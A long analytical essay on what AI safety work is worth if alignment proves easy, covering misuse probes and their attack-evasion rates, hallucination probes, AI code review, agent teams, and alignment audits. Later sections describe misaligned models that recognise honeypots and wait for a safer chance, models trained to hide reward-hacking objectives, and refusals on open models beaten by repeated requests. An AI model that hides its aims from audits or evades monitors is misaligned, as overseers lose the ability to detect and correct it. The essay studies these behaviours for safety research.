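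The monitor flagged 5% of the calibration conversations, which were deliberately difficult. At the same setting, it flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions. The difference matters because stopping 5% of ordinary users would drive them away.

The team also replayed attacks that had already worked against Beam. Originally, 8.27% of attempts had succeeded, while 0.56% both succeeded and escaped the probe. That is a large improvement, although the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe. At least one attack still escaped for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour tested.

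The paper also gives a more realistic measure of "almost free." On a server with four graphics chips and 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced the model's output by 4.8% when it shared one of the chips. Giving the probe its own fifth chip lowered the reduction to 0.6% but required 25% more hardware.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose a company handles 10 million exchanges between users and its model. A system that flags 0.38% of them produces 38,000 flags, and one that flags 0.05% produces 5,000. At five minutes per flag, one full-time reviewer would need about a year and a half to check the 38,000 flags and about ten weeks to check the 5,000.

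Suppose ten of the exchanges are harmful and the better system catches nine. Then 9 of its 5,000 flags are correct, or about 1 in 556. The other 4,991 flags fall on people such as toxicology students and novelists. With 38,000 flags and the same nine catches, only about 1 in 4,200 would be correct.

This happens with any test for something very rare, even a good one. The filter is still useful, because a student who gets an unnecessary refusal loses a few minutes, while one missed exchange could contribute to many deaths. A company can reasonably refuse to answer a flagged request, but closing the account or calling the police on a flag alone would nearly always punish someone innocent. For those decisions the company needs other evidence, such as repeated attempts from the same account.

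The proportion of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 1,000 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful and the system caught 900 of them with the same 5,000 flags, nearly one flag in five would be correct. Cyberattacks are probably more common than attempts to build weapons of mass destruction, so an exchange flagged for cyber misuse may deserve more suspicion than one flagged for weapons.

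### Attackers who go elsewhere

Blocking a request prevents harm only if the person can't get the same help somewhere else. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC explained that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

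Anyone can download an open model and run it on a private machine, where its developer can't monitor it. The model's safety training is also weak protection. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but that repeating the request a few times was enough to get past the refusal. Cost doesn't keep attackers away either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed Claude model, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

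An estimate of the benefit therefore has to include substitution:

harm prevented = serious attempts × share the filter stops × share with no good substitute × average harm per attempt

Suppose 100 people try to get a closed model's help with an attack, and the filter stops 90 of them. If 70 of those 90 then get equally good help from an open model, the filter has prevented 20 attacks. Counting only blocked requests would overstate the benefit more than fourfold.

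The share with no good substitute is the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and it depends partly on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Commentators at Lawfare judged that open models had become extremely useful for organising parts of an attack, although one of them, Kimi 2.5, was weaker at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

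A filter on the strongest closed models can therefore give defenders several months to prepare before the same skills become available without safeguards. A software company could use the closed model in those months to find and fix weaknesses in its products. If it does nothing, the filter only postpones the attack. The delay may be longer for the most advanced skills, because AISI warned that its results couldn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps it saw in two closed models in April 2026. Its figures cover only cyber skills, so they don't show how easily someone stopped by Anthropic's weapons filter could find help elsewhere.

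The NCSC mentions both illegal resellers and open models, but resellers weaken the case for filters less. A reseller's customers still use the developer's servers, so the developer's filters still check their requests. Better filters could make stolen or resold access less valuable to criminals.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more basic objection in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that whether text is dangerous usually depends on how somebody uses it, and the model doesn't have that information. An email asking a customer to check an invoice is ordinary business until a criminal adds a link to a fake bank. They conclude that the main defences against misuse should be outside the model, such as spam filters that protect the recipient.

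The NCSC's account supports them on routine attacks. None of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and the agency said standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A company worried about such attacks would gain more from installing software updates than from a better probe on someone else's model.

But a monitor is also outside the model, in a sense, and can use more context than a single message. A request for an invoice email looks more suspicious if the same user asked an hour earlier for a copy of a bank's login page. Filters also matter more where other defences are slow. A company can repair a server in days, but protecting a whole population from a new pathogen takes longer. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a system for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on the safeguards its developers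 build and how they test them. This claim is too strong for cyberattacks while good open models are available, but it is more plausible for dangerous skills that only a few closed models have.

Determined attackers can still get through all of these filters, but Anthropic considers filters important enough to delay its products for them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a passage from Amodei's essay about a decision separate from the six-week delay. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that it thought more capable models required.

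A pause costs Anthropic revenue, so it is better evidence of what the company believes than a statement of principle. It also points to a benefit that the formula above leaves out. If a company won't release a model until its filters are good enough, better filters let people benefit from the model sooner. A drug researcher who gets access three months earlier benefits from the filters even if nobody ever tries to misuse the model.

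This benefit could be large if alignment is easy, because misuse may then be the main remaining reason to hold back a very capable model. But the benefit exists only while companies keep to such a standard. The pause also shows that Anthropic still didn't have filters it considered adequate for its newest models ten months after publishing its improved system.

### How much interpretability contributed

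Even if filters prevent a good deal of harm, only part of the credit belongs to alignment research. Kramár and colleagues trace the linear probe to a 2016 interpretability paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who used it to find out what information could be read from the inner layers of a neural network. They trace the cascade to a 2001 paper by Paul Viola and Michael Jones on detecting objects in images quickly, which had nothing to do with alignment.

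Anthropic describes its probes as building on its interpretability research. The original idea came from that research, but most of the later improvements came from ordinary machine learning, which didn't require anyone to understand how the model represents a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues solved the problem of long inputs by changing how the probe combined its scores. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and closed roughly half the gap between a standard attention probe and the best performance possible. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe kept improving as they added labelled examples, up to about a million.

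Constitutional Classifiers++ allows a rough estimate of what the probe itself added. The earlier cascade, which had no probe, already refused slightly less real traffic than the final system and had similar measured resistance to attack. The probe did clearly cut the computation needed for the safeguards, by about eightfold. If the final system adds 1% to the cost of running a model, the version without a probe would add about 8%. A company that spends $1 billion a year on running its models would save about $70 million with the probe, so it would have a good commercial reason to develop probes even without help from alignment researchers.

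The saving may also prevent some misuse indirectly, because a company is more likely to screen all its traffic when screening is cheap. Some evidence suggests that the probe also helps directly. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the text classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining them stopped more of a fixed set of recorded attacks than combining two text classifiers did. Activations seem to contain information that a classifier reading only the text can miss.

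More advanced interpretability tools might add to this. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into many separate features, some of which people can recognise, such as a feature for computer code. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that probes using these features beat probes on raw activations when little computing power is available. But the probes that Google, Anthropic and Reflection AI describe all use raw activations, so these tools have contributed little to the benefit developers have obtained so far.

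Probes may only postpone some of the work they seem to save. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that people who use a probe without understanding the model put off that understanding until they have to check that the probe works. The essay is about probes for deception, where it is hard to know whether a model was really deceiving anyone. The problem is milder for misuse, because experts can usually read a request and agree on whether it was harmful. But the failure on long inputs was a similar case, since a developer could not have told from the probe's results on short messages that it would miss 99% of attacks.

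Developers also have to repeat some of this checking whenever they change the model. A probe's weights fit the activations of one version, and further training can change what those activations mean. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) notes that earlier research had not systematically tested whether probes stay reliable after routine updates. A company that updates its model every month may therefore need to test its probe every month and keep enough labelled attacks to retrain it.

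## Estimating the benefit for reliability

Most people who use an AI system just want a correct answer or a program that runs. If alignment is easy, honest mistakes may cause most of the harm that AI systems do when nobody intends any, so research that reduces those mistakes could be worth a lot.

### Honest mistakes and wrong aims

Suppose a model summarises a patient's record and leaves out a penicillin allergy. It may have overlooked the line, or its training may have rewarded short summaries so strongly that it drops details it could tell were important. The summary looks the same either way, but a model that learned to please its raters will probably leave out less in later summaries when it expects a check, whereas a model that overlooked the line is equally likely to repeat the slip whether doctors check every summary or none.

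If alignment is easy, models don't behave worse when nobody is checking, but they still overlook things, and long tasks give them more chances to. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and never notices its mistakes, has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without making any.

### Consistent errors and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is consistent. They gave models the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

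error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right dose of a drug is 100 mg. A steady model answers 110 every time, while an erratic model answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the steady model's error is all bias and the erratic model's is all variance.

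The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, coding tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Hard questions take longer, which might explain this, so the team also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but their errors were much less consistent. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy.

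Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI will tend to look like industrial accidents rather than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would leave many failures even if alignment is easy. But bias (consistent error) and variance (inconsistent error) don't correspond exactly to wrong goals and accidental mistakes. A model that learned a false date from a widely copied web page will repeat it every time without pursuing a wrong goal. The tasks they tested also had clear right answers, and the team believes that the models' training goals suited those tasks. The team warns that consistent error could come to dominate where developers reward the wrong behaviour. The break-in at Hugging Face fits that warning, since one of OpenAI's training runs had reinforced cheating.

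Averaging several attempts reduces random errors without requiring a look inside the model. It divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged, as the team confirmed with groups of up to 32 attempts. If bias and variance each contribute 100 to a model's error, averaging four attempts lowers the total from 200 to 125 but takes four times the compute. More attempts can never bring the total below 100, and averaging doesn't help when an agent has already deleted a file. Despite these limits, averaging is the baseline that a more elaborate tool has to beat.

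### Agents that succeed only sometimes

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their measures from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They asked whether an agent gets the same result each time, copes with changed conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and does little damage when it fails. They set aside value alignment and deliberate attacks, so their results are a reasonable first guide to the errors that would remain if alignment turned out to be easy, although some of the failures may not have been honest mistakes.

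The consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that books the right flight on all five attempts scores 1, one that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, because its user knows what to expect, so the score means little without the success rate.

The team tested 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. It ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made tools fail. Over two years of new models, accuracy improved a lot but overall reliability improved only a little, and barely at all on the general tasks. Agents mostly coped with broken tools, but many did worse when someone reworded a request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan".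 Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because large models have more ways of attempting a task.

Newer models were better calibrated. When they reported 80% confidence, they were right closer to 80% of the time. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without helping a user decide which answers to check, for example by reporting 80% confidence on every task and getting 80% of them right. On the general tasks, models had not clearly improved at giving their failures lower confidence than their successes, and some of the newest did worse.

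The study covers few tasks, with only one software set-up for each set of tasks, and companies have since released stronger models. But its main practical point doesn't depend on the exact scores. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable if it issues refunds unsupervised. Tools that find the failures could therefore be worth more than their effect on average accuracy suggests.

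### Detecting invented facts as the model writes

A model that doesn't know who wrote a court opinion may invent a plausible name, which researchers call a hallucination. Fact-checking software can break an answer into claims and search the web for each one, but a single sentence may contain dozens of claims to check. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) presents a probe that flags invented names, dates and citations as the model writes, with almost no extra computing.

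The team first had models write long answers to questions that call for many details. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each detail and labelled it as supported or unsupported. The team used those labels to train a probe that scores every token. In a phrase like "born in 2002", only the final digits may be wrong, so the training rewarded the probe for giving a high score to at least one token in each unsupported detail and low scores to all the tokens in supported ones.

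The main comparison was with semantic entropy, a method that involves generating several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and treating wide disagreement as a sign of invention. It doesn't read activations. The results below are for long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen invented detail scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

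| Method | AUC | Inventions caught when 10% of true details raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% |
| Probe plus small trained changes to the model | 0.90 | 72% |

Suppose an answer about a lawsuit contains 100 details, ten of them invented. The best probe would flag about seven of the invented details and nine of the true ones. A lawyer could then find most of the errors by checking 16 details instead of 100. Semantic entropy would flag about four of the invented details and nine of the true ones.

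The advantage is smaller on short trivia questions. For a smaller Llama model, measuring how uncertain it was about the next word worked slightly better than the linear probe. A probe on one model also detected made-up claims in other models' text nearly as well as in its own. Much of the signal therefore seems to be recoverable by running any capable model on the answer, without access to the model that wrote it.

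Obeso and colleagues also tested what happens when the system stops and says "I don't know" after a high score. Llama 3.3 70B had been getting fewer than 30% of the difficult questions it attempted right. Stopping raised that share, but reducing wrong answers meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right ones, which the team judged too large a loss for ordinary use. The web-search method used to produce the labels was also imperfect. In a test with planted errors, it missed about a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. A probe that only checks names and dates will also miss many mistakes about how real people and events are connected.

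### Using internal signals to train a model

A developer can also use probes to train a model to make up fewer facts. Prasad, Watts and colleagues tried this at Goodfire, an interpretability company, in *Features as Rewards* (2026). Reinforcement learning requires a score for each attempt. A computer can easily score a maths answer, but scoring a page of historical claims requires looking each one up. The team trained probes to predict the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model with access to web search, and then used the probes to score the model's attempts.

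They applied the method to Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, in three steps:

1. One probe finds factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates whether each claim is invented.
2. When a claim looks invented, the system asks Gemma to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
3. Further probes score the withdrawal or correction, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The complete system invented 58% fewer claims than the original model. Ten of those percentage points came from training Gemma to invent less, and 13 came from successful corrections. The other 35 came from inserting corrections into the text as Gemma wrote it, which led to fewer invented claims in the rest of the answer. Users of the trained model without the monitoring would therefore get only the 10% reduction. Without training, the monitor and inserted corrections reduced inventions by roughly 30%.

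Gemma didn't achieve this by making fewer claims. When writing without inserted corrections, it averaged about 63 claims per answer both before and after training. However, both the training labels and the final results came from Gemini's verdicts, so consistent errors by Gemini could have gone unnoticed despite the team's manual checks.

Prasad and colleagues compared probes with two methods that don't look inside the model. Scoring the first 300 training steps with probes cost about $3,800, while they estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost about $344,000, or 90 times as much. This comparison covers only cost, and the team still needed Gemini to label the probes' training data. They also had Gemma rate its own corrections from 1 to 10. With 256 candidate responses to choose from, choosing by probe succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than choosing by Gemma's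 ratings.

Like the model that Cundy and Gleave trained against a lie detector, Gemma didn't learn to fool the probes that scored it. The team had made this harder by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. If alignment is hard, training this way could still weaken a tool that the developer needs for catching deception. If alignment is easy, the likely downside is a less accurate fact-checker. The method is therefore more worthwhile if alignment is easy, which is unusual for a technique that came out of interpretability.

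### From critic models to AI code review

Oversight researchers try to catch errors by having one model look for faults in another's work. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built an early model of this kind, CriticGPT, at OpenAI. They paid programmers to hide subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The programmers then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT to write the kind the programmers preferred. Because the programmers had planted the bugs, they could easily tell whether a critique had found them.

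CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than experienced contractors did, although the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with it found about as many real bugs as it did alone, and reported fewer imaginary ones.

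Paying people to rank critiques is expensive. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic without human supervision by rewarding feedback that helped another model correct its code. Repeated rounds of criticism and revision raised success rates on difficult coding tests by up to 106%.

By December 2025, OpenAI had moved AI code review from experiments to routine use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that an AI reviewer checked every pull request (a proposed change to shared code) inside the company. They considered CriticGPT unsuitable, partly because it was designed for simpler tasks. The new reviewer could read the whole codebase and run the program, which helped it find more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

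The team deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs so that programmers wouldn't start ignoring it. It wanted comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes five, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being correct then saves 20 minutes on average. A comment with a 20% chance loses a minute on average, so the reviewer should leave it out.

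Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments, and to 46% of those on pull requests that AI had written entirely. These rates are good signs that the reviewer is useful, but they include minor corrections as well as serious ones. Trębacz and colleagues say that it has prevented several critical failures, but they don't estimate how many someone else would have caught.

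OpenAI uses the same underlying model to write code and to review it. The results on averaging suggest a weakness in this arrangement, because a model reviewing its own work should be better at catching its random slips than its consistent mistakes. So far, the team has found the reviewer similarly effective on code written by people and by AI. But when the reviewer had less computing power, its performance fell faster on AI-written code.

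### When code outruns its reviewers

The need for such tools depends on how much checking people still do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI and reached it in the tenth month. By then, about 90% of pull requests involved AI. The total number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

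| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and most of the extra ones were approved without comment. Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. AI review may have replaced human review well enough, or the missing human reviews may not have caught much anyway. Reversals are a crude measure, since they can miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the shift may be slower elsewhere.

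Open-source AI projects show a milder change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with traces of AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so it may have more to do with who uses AI than with how reviewers treat AI-written code.

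An estimate of the benefit should count only the bugs that would otherwise have got through:

bugs prevented = serious bugs × share other checks miss × share the AI reviewer finds × share programmers fix

Suppose a company's new code contains 100 serious bugs, and tests and human reviewers catch 60 of them. If the AI reviewer finds half of the remaining 40 and programmers fix three quarters of those, its benefit is 15 fewer bugs. Crediting it with half of all 100 bugs would overstate the benefit more than threefold. None of these studies measures the share of bugs that other checks miss, but that share should rise as people review less, which would make a good AI reviewer more valuable.

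### Tasks with no clear right answer

People may need even more help judging a model's work when no test can settle the question, such as whether a research plan is wise or a merger is a good idea, than when they can test whether a program works. Oversight research has done much worse on these harder questions. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike's best guess is that Anthropic made so little progress because the tasks for which it had reliable labels don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had nothing to improve. Similarly, a person choosing the better of two poems may do no better after an hour than after a minute. If he is right, researchers have been practising on the wrong tasks, and the methods could still work on tasks where reasoning helps.

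Leike also suggests that models doing research could get around the problem by trying many ideas, keeping the promising ones and replicating the most interesting results many times. A reader of his essay replied that closely related models tend to share the same errors of judgement, so no independent check would catch them. Repetition averages out random errors but not consistent ones, so the objection is strong wherever the judgement itself is at fault. It also applies fully to aligned models. An aligned model that consistently overrates small drug trials would still give bad advice, and every copy that checked its work would make the same mistake.

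### Teams that check less than one agent

Companies increasingly assign several agents to one job, which can cause failures that no single agent would produce. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating a patient cost $4,000 while discharging one cost $500. Even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of the 28 to catch 95% of cases, which would bring the average cost across all 100 patients to $1,445.

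The researchers compared programs built by one agent with programs built by a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two weaker models. But on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. So a company can't assume that a better model will make a safer team, or that a team that does well on one task will do well on another.

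Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when everyone in a crowd assumes someone else has called an ambulance. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program. They were less likely to test the whole program, to discover that it was missing sick patients, or to fix the problem once they knew. Across all the models, the gap averaged 24 points, but it fell to four after the researchers accounted for these three differences. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

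Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were instructed to look for safety problems in the whole system, and neither did a group chat. The best results came when the manager wrote down the safety requirements and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with authority to change any file. This is a reason to expect less from critic models, because a critic may inspect each part competently while no one is responsible for the finished product.

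Failing to test the finished program, as the teams did, is bad practice whatever balance a hospital wants between cost and safety. The teams' greater savings may not show unreliability, though, since the instructions asked for low costs as well as safety. The researchers treat the single agent's balance as the correct one, and a hospital might disagree. The remedy requires little more than different instructions and doesn't depend on any agent having bad aims, but it still needs testing on other models because the study used only Claude.

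### What changes if every model is honest

If alignment is easy, developers could more safely ask a model which details it is unsure of instead of using a probe, because a model with good aims has no reason to hide its doubts. The Goodfire experiment suggests that asking won't always be enough. Gemma had no obvious motive to praise its bad corrections, yet probes on its activations identified the good ones better than its own ratings did. Interpretability can therefore help even with an honest model, if the model's activations reveal something it fails to put into words. This advantage may shrink as models get better at judging their own answers.

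Some oversight research would lose most of its value. Developers would not need to stop a model that writes code from colluding with the model that reviews it, or to find bugs that a model had hidden on purpose. A reviewer would only have to catch mistakes that nobody had tried to hide, and developers could choose the cheapest reviewer that caught them.

Of the work that would still matter, AI code review has the strongest evidence of a large benefit, because programmers already act on its comments and human review is shrinking. The remedy for careless teams could also bring a large benefit for the money, if it works on models other than Claude. Detecting invented facts deserves less credit until it sacrifices fewer correct answers. Better oversight of tasks with no clear answer might be worth more than any of these, since one piece of bad advice about a drug trial can do more harm than hundreds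 of software bugs. However, a funder would be paying for a method that nobody has found yet.

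## Estimating the value of verification

A hospital may refuse to let an AI system handle prescriptions even if the system is aligned and rarely makes mistakes. A trial can measure its error rate, but a system with bad aims might behave well throughout the trial. Verification means producing evidence about a system's aims that is strong enough to act on. If alignment is easy but unproven, research that supplies this evidence could be worth as much as the benefits people miss while they wait for it.

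### Two models that pass the same tests

Suppose a company lets a model manage its accounts and leaves open what looks like an unmonitored way to transfer money. Researchers call this a honeypot. An aligned model doesn't take the money, because nobody at the company wants it to. A misaligned model that suspects a trap doesn't take it either, and waits for a safer chance. The company gets the same result in both cases, and more honeypots won't distinguish the two models if the misaligned one recognises them all.

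This is why Anthropic thought that good test results could fit either its best scenario or its worst, and hoped that interpretability research could distinguish them. The two models must differ internally, because they act differently once the trap is gone. The misaligned model has to infer that someone may be watching and act on that inference. A researcher who could follow those steps could detect the misalignment before the model stole anything.

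### How much a passed audit should reassure anyone

An alignment audit is a systematic search for a model's hidden aims and bad habits. Bayes' rule gives the confidence that a model is aligned after it passes:

confidence after a pass = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × m)

Here p is the confidence before the audit, a is the share of aligned models that pass, and m is the share of misaligned models that pass.

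Suppose experts are 90% confident that a model is aligned, and an audit passes 95% of aligned models. Out of 1,000 such models, 900 would be aligned, and 855 of those would pass. If half of the 100 misaligned models also pass, 94.5% of the 905 models that pass are aligned. If only five misaligned models pass, the figure is 99.4%.

If every deceptive model recognises the honeypots, misaligned models pass as often as aligned ones, so 95 of the 100 misaligned models pass and confidence stays at 90%. To make a pass more convincing, researchers mostly have to catch more misaligned models. Passing every aligned model, instead of 95% of them, would only raise confidence after a pass on the weaker audit from 94.5% to 94.7%.

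A model that fails an audit may still be aligned. The better audit fails 45 aligned models and 95 misaligned ones, so about a third of the models that fail it are aligned. Nearly half of the models that fail the weaker audit are aligned.

### When extra confidence is worth something

In an easy world, extra confidence is only worth something if it changes what somebody does. Suppose a release brings a benefit B if the model is aligned and a harm H if it is misaligned. A release is worthwhile on average when

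p × B > (1 − p) × H, which is the same as p > H / (B + H)

The developer needs 98% confidence if the harm would be 49 times the benefit, but only 85% if it would be a little under six times the benefit. A hospital might reasonably ask for 98% before letting a system change prescriptions and accept 85% for one that drafts letters to patients.

The table gives the outcome for a model that really is aligned, when experts start out 90% confident.

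| Confidence needed | No audit | Weaker audit (half of misaligned models pass) | Better audit (5% of misaligned models pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | No release | No release | 95% chance of release |
| 85% | Release | 95% chance of release | 95% chance of release |

If the developer needs 98% confidence that the model is aligned, only the better audit permits a release. If 85% is enough, the developer would have released the model without an audit, so either audit can only prevent the release. One in 20 aligned models fails the audit, and confidence in a model that fails drops well below 85%.

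The audit's value depends on how it changes the delay before release. Suppose the model would bring benefits worth $100 million a month, the audit takes a month, and a developer without good enough evidence waits six months for it to build up in other ways. At the 98% threshold, the better audit cuts the average wait for an aligned model from six months to 1.25, because 95% of these models come out after one month and the rest after six. The shorter wait is worth $475 million. At the 85% threshold, the developer would have released the model at once, so the same audit costs $125 million in lost benefits. Auditing the model during other preparations would lower the loss to about $30 million. These figures include no prevented harm, because in an easy world the model would not have caused any through misalignment.

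A developer who repeats the weaker audit to reach 98% confidence may learn little more from three passes than from one, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the next. Three passes would raise confidence to 98.4% if the results were independent.

Developers already release models without evidence this strong, so the lower threshold probably applies to most releases today. Audits are more likely to be worth their cost where one failure could do great damage. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude models to help train, monitor and assess later ones, and a saboteur in that position could pass its aims on to them.

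The benefit also shrinks as people become surer that alignment is easy. Once experts are more than 98% confident without an audit, even the strictest buyer in the example doesn't need one. Reaching that level of confidence could take a long time, because a good record with today's models doesn't settle how models with far greater capabilities will behave. Funders would also gain from learning early that alignment is easy. Suppose research that is useful only if alignment is hard costs $500 million a year. Finding out two years sooner that it isn't needed would free $1 billion for other work.

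### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a secret and ask others to find it. They do this because nobody has a supply of naturally deceptive models on which to measure how many would pass an audit.

In the best-known game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate without telling them the objective. Three of the teams found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that sparse autoencoders, which split activations into recognisable features, could recover the objective. Asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

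This was good evidence that interpretability can expose something a model doesn't disclose. But the game included no aligned models, so it gives some evidence of how many misaligned models an audit would catch and none of how many aligned models it would pass. The game is also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

### Audits that AI agents carry out

Anthropic built AI agents to do this work partly because they can start afresh as often as researchers like. According to *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, the company made three of them:

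- An investigator talks to a model, searches its training data and uses interpretability tools. In one case it guessed from a model's internals that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed this by testing it.
- An evaluation builder writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described. In 88% of runs, its tests correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it.
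- A red-teaming agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to read through many transcripts.

The investigator solved the game from Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts, because it tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When another agent combined the findings of many investigators, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability and the training-data search were key to those successes. Anthropic had developed the investigator on the same game, so the rate on an unfamiliar game could be lower.

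AuditBench tested that more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, then questioned each version and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

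| Tools the investigator had | Secrets found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation plus an "honesty" adjustment to the model's activations | 22.3% |
| Conversation plus a helper model that has the target continue many varied pieces of text | 58.0% |

The best tool didn't use the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40% to 47% on the easiest group of models to audit, but made it slightly less successful on models trained more strongly against confessing. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 runs, up from one. With each of two text-based tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

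Differences in training may explain much of the contrast with the earlier game. The easiest models to audit were trained on documents describing their hidden behaviour, a method Sheshadri and colleagues adapted from Marks's team. Models trained on examples of the behaviour were harder to audit. The investigator also often couldn't use what the tools gave it. For example, the honesty adjustment made models report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on them. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

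If the best AuditBench result held for real misaligned models, 42% of them would pass the audit. Assuming that 95% of aligned models pass, a pass would raise confidence that a model is aligned from 90% to about 95%, which is close to the weaker audit in the example. On the hardest group of models, the investigator found only 22% of secrets on average across all the tools. At that rate, a pass would raise confidence to less than 92%.

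Even these estimates may not apply to a model that became misaligned by accident. Narrow training tends to leave clear traces, which could make planted secrets easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with planted behaviours also helps with those that arise naturally.

### Good models that fail

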